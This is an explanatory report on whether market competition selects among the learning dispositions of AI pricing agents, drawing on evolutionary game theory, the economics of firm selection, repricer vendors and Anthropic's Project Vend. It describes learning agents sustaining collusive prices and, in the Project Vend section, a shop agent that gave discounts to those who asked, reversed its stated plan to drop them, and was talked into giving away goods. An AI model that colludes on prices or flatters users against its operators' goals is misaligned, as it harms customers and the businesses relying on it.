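# Does market competition among AI agents select for ways of learning?

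## What does it mean to say that a market selects learning dispositions?

Many firms now use software to set prices, place bids and do some of their bargaining. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to set the prices of roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. A *deployed agent* is software that does this work for a firm in a live market. Many deployed agents learn by trying a price, recording the profit and shifting towards whatever earned more.

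Firms also revise their choice of agent. They keep agents that seem to do well, copy agents used elsewhere, change settings, and retire agents that do poorly. Across a market, these decisions change which agents are common. They may also change which *learning dispositions* are common. A learning disposition is the way an agent changes its behaviour in response to results, including how fast, from what evidence, and towards what goal.

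Suppose six online shops with equal sales sell similar headphones. Three use a pricing agent that moves straight to the price it calculates to be best, and three use one that moves only halfway there each time. A year later, one shop with the slower agent has closed and another has replaced its agent with a copy of the quick one, so four of the five remaining shops use quick agents. Saying that the market selected for quick adjustment means that the trait became more common because firms kept and copied agents with it at a higher rate than agents without it. An agent's *fitness* is the rate at which firms keep and copy it. Fitness need not track profit, since a discount from the vendor could also raise it.

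### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists have a standard test for whether a population evolves by natural selection that does not refer to genes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, quotes Lewontin's 1985 wording, which gives the usual short names: variation, heredity and differential fitness (often "differential success").

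The headphone shops meet all three conditions, but they could easily have failed to. If all six had bought the same agent with the same settings, there would have been no variation. If the vendor had reset the adjustment speed at every new installation, there would have been no heredity, because the copy would not have resembled its source. And if shops had changed agents at random, quick and slow agents would have been equally successful on average.

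Lewontin's conditions for selection also don't require genes or scarcity. He wrote that the inheritance could be Mendelian, cytoplasmic or cultural, so a firm copying a settings file counts. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. In the same way, a pricing agent can spread through a growing market in which no shop loses money. Lewontin added that once selection has brought a population to equilibrium, the correlation in fitness between parent and offspring disappears. A market in which every surviving agent does equally well may therefore have finished selecting, and a snapshot of it would look much like one of a market that never selected.

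Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will eventually meet these conditions outside the laboratory. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) cite his argument in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and build a small market that meets the conditions by design. Agents that go bankrupt disappear, and altered copies of profitable agents replace them. The paper presents this as roughly similar to how people already try several agents, discontinue the poor performers and copy the good ones.

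### Three processes under one name

"Market selection" can refer to the failure of firms, to the movement of customers between firms, or to the replacement of agents inside firms that carry on as before. The three can produce nearly the same figures. Go back to the six shops, where quick agents account for half of all sales, and let one thing happen at a time:

- One shop with a slow agent closes and its customers spread evenly over the other five. Quick agents now account for 60% of sales.
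- No shop closes, but each shop with a quick agent grows from a sixth of the market to a fifth. Quick agents again account for 60%.
- No shop closes and no customer moves, but one shop replaces its slow agent with a copy of the quick one. The figure rises to 67%.

Economists face the same problem when they ask why an industry has become more productive, and their method also works here. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split the change in an industry's average productivity into four parts: (1) the change in the unweighted average among surviving firms, (2) the change in how closely market share is related to productivity among those firms, (3) the contribution of firms that enter, and (4) the contribution of firms that leave. If we replace productivity with whether a firm has a quick agent, the closure counts in the fourth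 part, the movement of customers in the second, and the replacement in the first. For Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that older methods misjudged the contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth.

For learning dispositions, the first part has to be divided further, and productivity data can't be used to do this. The average among surviving shops rises just as much whether a shop copies a quick agent, a slow agent's own learning makes it quicker, or a shop's engineers write a quick agent from scratch, but only copying is selection. The movement of customers gives each quick agent more sales to price without changing the number of quick agents, so it counts as selection only if how common a trait is is measured by transactions rather than by agents.

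### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

A market small enough to solve by hand will serve for the rest of the argument. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products and have no costs. If they charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 − 2p₁ + p₂

units, and seller 2 sells the mirror image, q₂ = 100 − 2p₂ + p₁. A seller loses two customers for each unit it adds to its own price and gains one for each unit its rival adds.

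Seller 1's profit is p₁(100 − 2p₁ + p₂). For a given p₂, this peaks where 100 − 4p₁ + p₂ = 0, so seller 1's best reply is p₁ = 25 + p₂/4. Seller 2's best reply has the same form. Both sellers are at their best reply only when they charge the same price p, where p = 25 + p/4, which gives p = 33.3. Each then sells 66.7 units and earns 2,222. A Macmillan economics textbook has the same example at nine times the scale, with two snowboard makers and 900 in place of 100, which gives a price of 300 and sales of 600 each.

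That pair of prices is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. With π₁ for seller 1's profit and stars for the equilibrium prices, the condition is

π₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ π₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every other price p₁,

together with the same condition for seller 2.

The sellers could do better together. If both charge p, each earns p(100 − p), which is greatest at p = 50, where each sells 50 units and earns 2,500. But 50 is not an equilibrium, as the profits of a seller who must pick one of the two benchmark prices show:

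| Seller's own price | Profit if rival charges 33.3 | Profit if rival charges 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,778 |
| 50 | 1,667 | 2,500 |

Whatever the rival does, a price of 33.3 earns more than a price of 50. The best reply to a rival at 50 is 37.5, which earns about 2,812 and cuts the rival's profit to 1,875. Much of the research on pricing algorithms concerns the gap between the two benchmark prices. Bichler and colleagues explain that researchers use the term "algorithmic collusion" when learning agents end up above the Nash price although their designers did not program them to.

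### The trait and the price

An observer can infer little about an agent from seeing it charge 33.3. Suppose that two sellers start at 50 and that each replies to the other's last price in every round. The fast agent moves all the way to its best reply, while the slow one moves only halfway. In the first round the fast agent drops to 37.5 and the slow one to 43.75. Two rounds later they are at 34.8 and 36.5, and both keep falling towards 33.3. After a few more rounds they would charge the same price, and the observer could not tell which agent was which. But over the first three rounds the fast agent earned 7,322 and the slow one 6,700.

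Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) model this separation in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*. Two firms each choose a learning rate, which sets how strongly an agent reacts to the slope of its profits, and then let the agents set prices. Every positive learning rate eventually leads to the same low price, but the choice still matters to the firms because they care about the discounted profit they earn along the way.

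Prices can also change while learning dispositions stay the same. If demand rises, so that 130 replaces 100 in both equations, the same fast and slow agents move toward 43.3. A claim about selection for learning dispositions is about the learning rule, so a change in the prices agents charge is only indirect evidence for or against it.

Speed is one of several such traits. Another is how often an agent *explores*, that is, tries prices other than the one that has earned most so far. Bichler and colleagues report simulations in which sellers' agents that explored enough showed no collusion. Some agents learn only from the profit at the price they set, while others also track rivals' prices and may model how a rival will respond. Some learning rules copy whatever a successful competitor did. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues,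 2021) gives a more formal inventory. It separates a strategy, which fixes what a player does next given past play, from the learning rule that revises the strategy. The rule has four components: the strategies a player may start from, the way it generates alternatives, the goals by which it judges them, and the priority it gives each goal when they conflict.

### Stability and spread

Once a firm can choose how its agent learns, there are two games. The agents play a pricing game, and the firms play an *algorithm-choice game* whose payoffs are the profits their agents earn. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) models this with two designers who each fix the parameters of one pricing algorithm. In equilibrium, each designer's settings are the best reply to the other's. A learning method can look attractive in the pricing game but fail in the algorithm-choice game. *Convergence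 to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) discusses an argument by den Boer and colleagues about Q-learning, a trial-and-error method common in this research. They argue that if rivals can exploit an algorithm while it trains, rational firms would do so and would move to other pricing strategies.

The two-seller market gives a small algorithm-choice game of its own. These are an agent's total profits over three rounds, for two different starting prices:

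| Agent | Rival | Both start at 50 | Both start at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 6,830 | 6,509 |
| Fast | Slow | 7,322 | 6,158 |
| Slow | Fast | 6,700 | 6,294 |
| Slow | Slow | 7,199 | 6,000 |

Nash equilibrium does not settle which rule would last in a population, because it permits a newcomer that does exactly as well as everyone else and so can drift in. The stricter idea is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), where π(a | b) is the payoff of a against b, a strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if for every alternative μ

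π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

The second clause covers a newcomer that ties with the incumbent: the newcomer must do worse against its own kind than the incumbent does against the newcomer. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. From a starting price of 50, fast meets the first clause, because a fast agent earns 6,830 against fast agents and a slow agent earns 6,700 against them. Slow is not evolutionarily stable, although a market of slow agents earns more than a market of fast ones, because a lone fast agent among slow agents earns 7,322, more than their 7,199.

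This definition assumes a large population. When there are few sellers, the comparison also depends on the newcomer's effect on its rivals. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, compares the newcomer's profit with the average of all the other firms, both in its own market and in similar markets elsewhere. When both sellers start at 20, a fast agent facing a slow one earns 6,158 and its rival earns 6,294. If these two sellers are the whole population, the fast agent does worse than its rival, and slow is the stable rule. If there is also a second market, where two slow sellers earn 6,000 each, the average of the other three firms is 6,098, and the fast agent does better than that. An advantage that comes from an agent's effect on its rivals is the root of what economists call spite.

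Stability leaves open how a population gets anywhere. For that, evolutionary game theory uses *replicator dynamics*, in which a type grows when it does better than average. If x is the share of fast agents, W their average payoff and W̄ the average over all agents, then the share in the next round is

x′ = x · W / W̄.

If firms copy agents in proportion to profit, starting at 50, and one agent in ten is fast, the fast agents earn an average of 7,273 and the whole population 7,161. The fast agents' share therefore rises from 10% to about 10.2% in one round, and at that pace they need about 125 rounds to reach half the market. They would reach it far sooner if firms copied only the top earner. The formula therefore assumes a particular way that firms choose agents, and that assumption has to come from evidence about firms.

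McAvoy and colleagues applied the same equation to learning rules themselves. On a short timescale, each player keeps its rule and uses it to adjust its strategy. On a longer one, rules spread according to how well the players using them did, either because others imitate successful learners or because successful learners have more offspring. One rule, the selfish one, accepts any change that raises the player's own payoff. The other raises the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close and narrows the gap when they are not. In a repeated game where a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, the selfish rule dominated when players had fewer than about 20 learning steps before the rules were compared. After about 60 steps, the other rule dominated, and a small minority of players using it was enough to drive out the selfish rule. For deployed agents, the counterpart of those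 steps is the learning an agent does within one *retraining cycle*, the interval after which a vendor or firm replaces its weights, prompt or settings.

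## What do economists mean when they say that firms evolve?

The idea that markets select among firms began as a response to a problem with the textbook theory that firms maximise profit. A firm that doesn't know how customers and rivals will react faces a range of possible profits for each price it could charge, and these ranges overlap. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise profit" then gives a firm no guidance about what to do. He proposed looking at what happens to firms afterwards rather than at their intentions. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the survivors reasoned well, followed a habit or got lucky.

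In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic the next day, even though none of the travellers knew. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, even though no driver changes course.

The same reasoning gives predictions about industries. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that it has not changed its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average ratio of labour to capital still falls. Similarly, prices in a market full of software agents could come to look well calculated even if no agent got better at calculating.

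Alchian illustrated the role of luck with a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians are paired off, and each pair tosses coins once a second for eight hours a day until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years a dozen or so. A firm's long life is therefore poor evidence of skill unless one knows how many firms started out. Similarly, if 1,000 equally good pricing agents each have an even chance of beating their market's average in any quarter, about four of them will beat it eight quarters in a row.

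He thought that firms copy what seems to have worked elsewhere rather than act at random, and he explained conventional mark-ups and standard accounting ratios in this way. Some firms copy badly and find something better by accident. He drew an explicit analogy with biology, in which imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

### From survivors to maximisers

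Three years later Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that economists could go on assuming that firms maximise their returns, because a firm whose behaviour fit the assumption would prosper and acquire the resources to expand, while other firms would tend to lose resources. The behaviour itself could come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, points out that Alchian's claim is much weaker, because it requires survivors only to be better than their actual competitors, while Friedman's requires them to be as good as possible.

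How much this matters depends on how hard it is to break even. A market with comfortable margins will keep many badly priced firms alive. In the two-seller market, with the rival at the Nash price of 33.3, a seller charging p earns p(133.3 − 2p) before fixed costs. If staying in business costs 1,000 a round, the seller survives at any price between about 9 and 58. If it costs 2,000, the range shrinks to between about 23 and 44. Survival requires a price of 33.3 only when fixed costs reach 2,222, the most the seller can earn.

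Sidney Winter studied Friedman's argument in his doctoral work. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what would have to be true for selection to leave only firms that behave like profit maximisers. He built simple models of an industry to find out. Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several issues Friedman had not mentioned.

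Some of those assumptions are fairly easy to see. First, some firm has to try the profit-maximising behaviour. Alchian had noticed that how common a behaviour becomes depends on the chance that some firm tries it, as well as on the chance that it survives once tried. Second, the behaviour has to persist, so "random chance" is an odd item on Friedman's list. A firm that finds the right price this year by tossing a coin is no more likely to charge it next year, so giving that firm more resources does not make the right price more common. Third, profitable firms have to grow. A family business that earns a great deal but pays it all out as dividends does not take customers from other firms.

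Selection also needs time and a reasonably clear signal of skill. The introduction to the journal issue describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison, calibrated to evidence on real populations of organisations, in which competition took a very long time to settle and weaker strategies often survived if they had become established early. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is its skill plus noise. When the noise carries over from one period to the next and extreme values are common, the best results increasingly reflect noise, and selection works against the most skilled firms.

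Markets with few sellers raise a separate difficulty. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can outlast its rivals by giving up some profit if this reduces their profits by more.

Winter wanted a theory of the firm that would explain when it is reasonable to assume profit maximisation and when it is not.

### Routines, search and growth

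Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson based their evolutionary theory on what persists in a firm. Winter (1968), in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, listed a firm's "existing patterns of routine activity" among the attributes that make it a significant entity. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, made the *routine* the economic counterpart of the gene. A routine is a firm's regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, ordering stock or deciding how much to spend on research.

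In economists' evolutionary models, profitable firms add capacity and unprofitable firms shrink, so the routines of profitable firms govern a growing share of the industry's output. Firms with poor results search for better routines, while firms with good results mostly keep the ones they have. This deliberate search is the source of new variation. Before these models were developed, Edith Penrose had already objected to biological analogies on the ground that firms change on purpose. Neither firms nor routines have offspring in the ordinary sense, and a good routine can spread simply because the firm that has it grows.

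Economists usually write the growth part as a replicator equation like the earlier one for fast agents, but for market shares and in continuous time. If sᵢ is firm i's share of the market, then

dsᵢ/dt = β sᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē), where Ē = s₁E₁ + s₂E₂ + … + sₙEₙ.

Eᵢ is the firm's competitiveness, meaning whatever makes firms gain share in that market. Ē is the average competitiveness, weighted by firm size, so a firm gains share only if its competitiveness is above average. Multiplying by sᵢ makes the change in a firm's share proportional to its size. β sets how fast shares change, and if it is zero, they stay fixed however much the firms differ.

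Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and colleagues, in *Pricing Routines and Industrial Dynamics*, derive a version of the equation from the behaviour of customers, with competitiveness equal to minus the price. Every customer buys one unit per period and rarely compares all the prices on offer. Customers of firms i and j run into each other at the rate β sᵢ sⱼ, and those paying more switch at a rate equal to the price gap. Firm i therefore gains β sᵢ sⱼ (pⱼ − pᵢ) from firm j. Adding this up over all the other firms gives

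dsᵢ/dt = β sᵢ (p̄ − pᵢ),

where p̄ is the average price that customers pay. If β is 0.01 and the average price is 33, a firm with 20% of the market and a price of 30 gains 0.6 of a percentage point per period. A firm with 1% of the market and the same price gains only 0.03, because it has few customers to spread the word. If firms held their prices fixed, the average price would fall at a rate of β times the variance of prices across customers. Lewontin's requirement of variation is visible in the formula, since with no variance there is no change.

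If firms grow out of retained profits, as in Nelson and Winter's models, competitiveness is the profit rate instead. The two versions can favour different firms. A seller that makes no profit on each sale will attract bargain hunters but will have no money from profits to build capacity.

In Almudi and colleagues' model, each firm raises its price as its market share grows. One of the rules they consider is pᵢ = 1 + αᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ is the firm's price, 1 is the unit cost, sᵢ is the firm's market share, and αᵢ measures how strongly its price responds to that share. In this report's terms, αᵢ is a learning disposition. Suppose two firms start with half the market each, one with an α of 1 and the other with an α of 2. The first charges 1.50 and the second 2.00, so customers move to the first firm. Its price rises and the other firm's price falls until the first firm has two-thirds of the market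 and both charge 1.67. Customers then have no reason to switch, so selection stops with both dispositions still in use.

### How strong selection among firms is

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan used census records to estimate how much selection contributed to the roughly 10% rise in American manufacturing productivity between 1977 and 1987. About half of the rise came from improvement inside factories that stayed open throughout. About a quarter came from new factories being more productive than the ones that closed. Much of the rest came from factories that improved and expanded over the same years, which mixes learning with selection. Output moving towards factories that were already more productive at the start had only a small effect, though this is the effect that corresponds most closely to the replicator equation.

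In 1990s retailing, by contrast, the same three economists found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Large national chains contributed disproportionately by opening branches as independent shops closed. This is selection with copying, because a chain installs its existing routines in a new branch.

Both studies measure productivity from revenue, so a factory that charges high prices can look more efficient than it is. In 2008 Foster, Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson avoided this problem by studying eleven products, including ready-mixed concrete, cardboard boxes and sugar, for which the census recorded physical quantities as well as sales. This let them separate what a factory made from what it charged. Factories that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so the revenue measure had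 understated their advantage. New factories also charged less than established ones. Survival depended on profitability, which reflected both efficiency and demand, but differences in demand between factories affected survival more than differences in efficiency did.

This matters for pricing agents because an agent that finds customers willing to pay more would raise its firm's chances of survival without making production more efficient. Standard productivity data would count the extra revenue as efficiency. The census figures don't show how any factory set its prices, but they do show that selection among firms happens, that its strength varies enormously by industry, and that its effects can take a decade to appear.

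### The deployed agent as a routine

Setting prices is a textbook example of a routine, and a deployed agent does it. It is less obvious whether the agent can also fill the role that routines have in the theory. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) uses a fairly clear test from Godfrey-Smith, under which Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way that explains the similarity. The anthropologist Robert Aunger adds that Y must get the relevant information from X, and that one thing must become two.

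A shop that copies another shop's settings file meets all of these conditions, and does so more directly than people who pick up each other's habits. Hodgson and Knudsen explain that habits pass between people through behaviour. One person imitates what another does and in time acquires a similar habit, though their brains need not be similar. The shop's software can copy the underlying instructions, which is closer to what happens with genes.

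But the agent is seldom the whole routine. Staff set price floors, override prices they don't like and decide when to review the results, so two firms with identical agents can have different pricing routines. If both sellers in the small market use the fast agent, and the staff of one set a floor of 40, that firm's agent will settle at 40 and the other's will settle at 35, the best reply to 40.

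A learning agent also blurs Nelson and Winter's distinction between routine and search, because it looks for better prices as part of its ordinary work. Its way of learning, provided that it stays the same, is therefore a better candidate for the inherited unit than the price it charged last week.

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that a firm is the *interactor* for its routines. They borrow the term from the philosopher David Hull, who used it for an entity whose dealings with its environment determine what happens to the replicators inside it. When a retailer goes bankrupt, its pricing agent goes out of use along with its warehouse system, returns policy and lease, regardless of which one caused the failure.

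Bankruptcy selects only weakly among agents. Suppose 500 retailers use a good pricing agent and 500 use a poor one, and that each year 10% of those with the poor agent close, compared with 9.5% of those with the good one. After ten years, 359 retailers are left, and the share using the good agent has risen from 50% to a little over 51%.

Selection can even favor the worse agent. Suppose half the retailers have cheap warehouses and close at a rate of 5% a year, the other half close at 15%, and the good agent cuts either rate by half a percentage point, as before. Suppose also that 60% of the retailers with cheap warehouses and 40% of the others happen to use the poor agent. It starts with half the market, and every firm using it is more likely to close than it would be with the good agent. Yet after ten years, about 54% of the surviving retailers use the poor agent.

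Biologists say that a disadvantageous trait of this kind "hitchhikes" on a favoured one. The introduction to the journal issue describes a similar idea about organisations, which William Barnett calls compensatory fitness. Large organisations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so they can survive even if they are weak competitors, whereas small organisations have to be strong competitors to survive. Barnett predicted, and found, that large survivors put less competitive pressure on others. We therefore can't infer that the biggest surviving firms have the best agents.

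When a firm replaces its agent, selection acts on the agent directly. The firm keeps its warehouse and lease and changes only the software, so the agent becomes its own interactor and the firm becomes part of the agent's environment. In the first example of 1,000 retailers, if none closed but each year a tenth of those with the poor agent swapped it for a copy of the good one, the good agent's share would rise from 50% to 83% in ten years. A firm can also replace its agent whenever it reviews its software, but it can go bankrupt only once.

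A firm can also replace an agent with a new one that isn't a copy of any other. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006), in *Economic Darwinism*, observe that a company that fires its manager hires a new person with fresh ideas, not a clone of a more successful manager. In their model, newcomers with arbitrary strategies replace the lowest earners, everyone else keeps their strategy, and occasionally someone changes strategy at random. For a large class of games, the market still spends nearly all its time at particular strategies, which are generally not those of the Nash equilibrium. Copying is therefore unnecessary if bad performers leave and good performers keep doing what they were doing, which gives the process a weak form of heredity. A firm that scraps a poor agent and writes a new one from scratch fits this model better than it fits the replicator equation.

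Fast replacement does little to spread the better agent if firms misjudge which agent is better. In the same example, if 10% of the retailers with the poor agent switch to the good one each year but 8% of those with the good agent switch to the poor one, the good agent has 55% of the market after ten years instead of 83%.

Such mistakes are easy to make, for a reason Alchian gave when he explained why trial and error may not lead a firm to the best course of action. A firm learns from a trial only if it can compare the result with what another action would have brought, and a changing environment prevents that comparison. A retailer that changes its pricing agent in November and sees profits rise cannot tell how much of the rise came from Christmas shopping unless it keeps the old agent running on similar products over the same weeks.

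## How do deployed agents differ, and how are their traits copied?

A deployed agent has several layers, and each can come from a different source, so a shop that copies another shop's settings file gets only part of that shop's agent. Many newer agents run on a *large language model* (LLM), a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. The bottom layer of such an agent is the *base model*, the general-purpose LLM as its developer released it. A vendor may train it further for a particular job, which produces *fine-tuned weights* (weights are the numbers that training adjusts). The *prompt* is the agent's standing written instructions, and its *tools* are the programs it uses to look up stock, read rivals' prices or keep notes. *Parameters* are settings such as a minimum price or a learning rate. Older pricing agents contain no LLM and consist mostly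 of rules and parameters.

| Layer | Who can copy it | How faithful the copy is | Does a learning disposition come with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Any customer of the developer, or anyone if the developer publishes the weights | Exact, until the developer withdraws that version | Partly |
| Fine-tuned weights | The vendor or firm that holds the file | Exact | Mostly, if the other layers stay the same |
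| Prompt | Anyone who gets hold of the text | Word for word | Only if the new agent's model responds to it in the same way |
| Tools and memory | Holders of the code; rivals can build something similar | Exact from the code, rough otherwise | Largely, because they determine what evidence the agent sees |
| Parameters | The firm, the vendor, or a rival that can work them out | Exact | Yes, if the new software uses them in the same way |
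| Training data | Whoever holds the data | Exact, but retraining on it gives a similar agent, not an identical one | Partly |

Even an exact copy of a setting can make a new agent behave differently. Suppose the slow agent in the two-seller market reprices once a day, each time closing half the remaining gap to its best price. If another shop copies that setting into software that reprices every hour, the new agent closes 87.5% of the gap in three hours, provided the rival's price doesn't change.

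With LLM agents, it is harder to say which layer holds the disposition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents sell identical products in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Some agents saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and named one price every period. When these agents played each other, they could keep prices well above cost. Other agents received a summary of their own past profits and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods. Their prices drifted down towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. Still, it means a firm could copy a rival's model and prompt, show the agent a different history, and end up with a different kind of learner.

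### Where sellers get their agents

An online seller can rent a pricing agent, or *repricer*, for a few dozen euros a month. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, catalogued 185 of them from 130 firms, using the vendors' own descriptions. Fixed-rule repricers follow the seller's instructions, such as Prisync's option to stay 5 euros above the cheapest competitor as long as the price is at least 5 euros above cost. Self-learning repricers adjust their own behaviour. BQool's lets the seller choose a goal somewhere between selling quickly and earning the most on each unit.

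Self-learning products also differ in learning disposition, including how much they experiment, whether they weigh future profits against present ones, and how much they assume about the market at the start. Calzolari and Hanspach add that vendors often train such agents in simulated markets first, so a new client may inherit what the agent learned there as well as its way of learning.

Much less of this variety may be in use. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that rule-based tools are still far more common in online retail than learning ones. An earlier survey of algorithmic pricing by Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that real sellers make much use of Q-learning, the method that dominates academic simulations. A fixed rule has a minimal learning disposition. It responds to results, such as losing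 a sale to a cheaper rival, but always in the same way.

Calzolari and Hanspach's catalogue leaves out software that retailers write for themselves. It also counts products rather than customers, so it reveals little about how concentrated the market is. If 130 vendors had equal shares, two sellers picked at random would use the same vendor less than 1% of the time. If one vendor had 60% of sellers and the other 129 split the rest equally, two random sellers would use the same vendor 36% of the time.

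Amazon, which supplies its own pricing tools, is the obvious candidate for a dominant vendor on its marketplace. Amazon's *From sellers to solution providers* reports that more than 2,700 outside companies make software for its sellers, though their tools do many jobs besides pricing. In the survey behind EcomCrew's *How Amazon Quietly Replaced Your Favorite Seller Tools*, 60% of respondents used no repricing software, up from 33% in 2021, and the article attributes the increase to Amazon's built-in features. This evidence is weak because only about 30 sellers seem to have answered, and they chose to take part.

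Amazon's Seller Assistant, an AI agent that offers sales projections and suggests product improvements, had more than 230,000 monthly users in 2025. Sellers followed its recommendations 90% of the time, according to Amazon figures reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon Sellers Gain Sales and Cut Costs With AI Tools*.

Different vendors can also build on the same base model. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a blueprint for retail and travel companies. According to Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude*, the blueprint includes a reference merchant agent, and an engineering team can get an agent running in days. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues describe how the merchant agent in such blueprints can prepare price changes for a person to approve. Two competing retailers could therefore have agents that share a model and much of their code without either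 retailer knowing. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens because vendors of pricing software often keep its details secret.

### What a shared supplier does to variation

Hillenbrand and colleagues tested how much the design of a pricing tool affects what its users choose. They gave participants a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers. Two sellers competed for 50 periods, with prices between 2 and 10, and the seller with the lower price made the sale. Each participant chose a starting price, one rule for pricing after winning a sale and another for pricing after losing one. They could not change these choices until the 50 periods were over. The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct strategies.

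Most of the features added to the dashboard raised prices. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, and others could ask an LLM for advice or choose a ready-made strategy. Average prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, which matches the rival's price. A default can therefore make a market more uniform even when sellers are free to choose something else, whatever the vendor's reasons for preferring it.

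Vendors of pricing software also invent traits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers cut their prices by about 17% after they started using repricers. To avoid such undercutting, vendors developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise prices in the hope that competitors will follow. A seller can get this feature from its vendor without having seen it work for another seller.

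This makes copying very fast. In the earlier example, quick agents needed about 125 rounds to grow from a tenth of the market to half. A vendor that supplies half the market could bring them to that share with one overnight update. Whether the update counts as selection depends on why the vendor sent it. It counts if the vendor tried two versions and kept the one whose clients renewed more often, even though only two versions competed, but not if an engineer simply preferred the new version.

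Luck matters more when so few people choose. Suppose anyone choosing between a good agent and a poor one picks the good one 60% of the time. If 1,000 sellers choose separately, about 600 end up with the good agent. If one vendor chooses for all of them, there is a 40% chance that all 1,000 get the poor one. No seller would then be running the good agent, so sellers could not learn from one another that it was better.

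### Project Vend

Anthropic has published two accounts of an agent that its operators revised over many months. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the prompt, which included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

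The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and passed up a $100 offer for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. It also gave discounts to many of the employees who asked. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers" were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributed much of this to a lack of good tools and careful prompts, and speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests.

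For the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, the operators changed several layers:

- They replaced the base model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5.
- They updated the instructions in light of the first phase and made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.
- They added a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.
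- They gave Claudius two colleagues, an agent that acted as chief executive and one that made merchandise.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thought the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes, but that the chief executive agent may have been a hindrance. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributed to the two agents having the same underlying model.

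Most of this was redesign rather than selection. The operators found particular faults in one agent and wrote fixes for them, instead of running a population of shopkeepers and copying the best. They also changed many things in overlapping steps, so we can't tell from the profits how much each change contributed. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried both set-ups, which was the closest thing to a side-by-side test, and they still found ways to get free goods.

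There was also inheritance, since the updated instructions drew on the earlier version. They partly meet the test that Hodgson and Knudsen took from Godfrey-Smith, which requires the source to help explain why the copy resembles it. Claudius's eagerness to please survived every revision. Anthropic suspects that it comes from training the models to be helpful. If so, Claudius inherited it through the base model, even though it was a handicap in the shop. Helpfulness is an advantage in many of Claude's other uses, and those uses presumably have more influence on Anthropic's training than the shop does.

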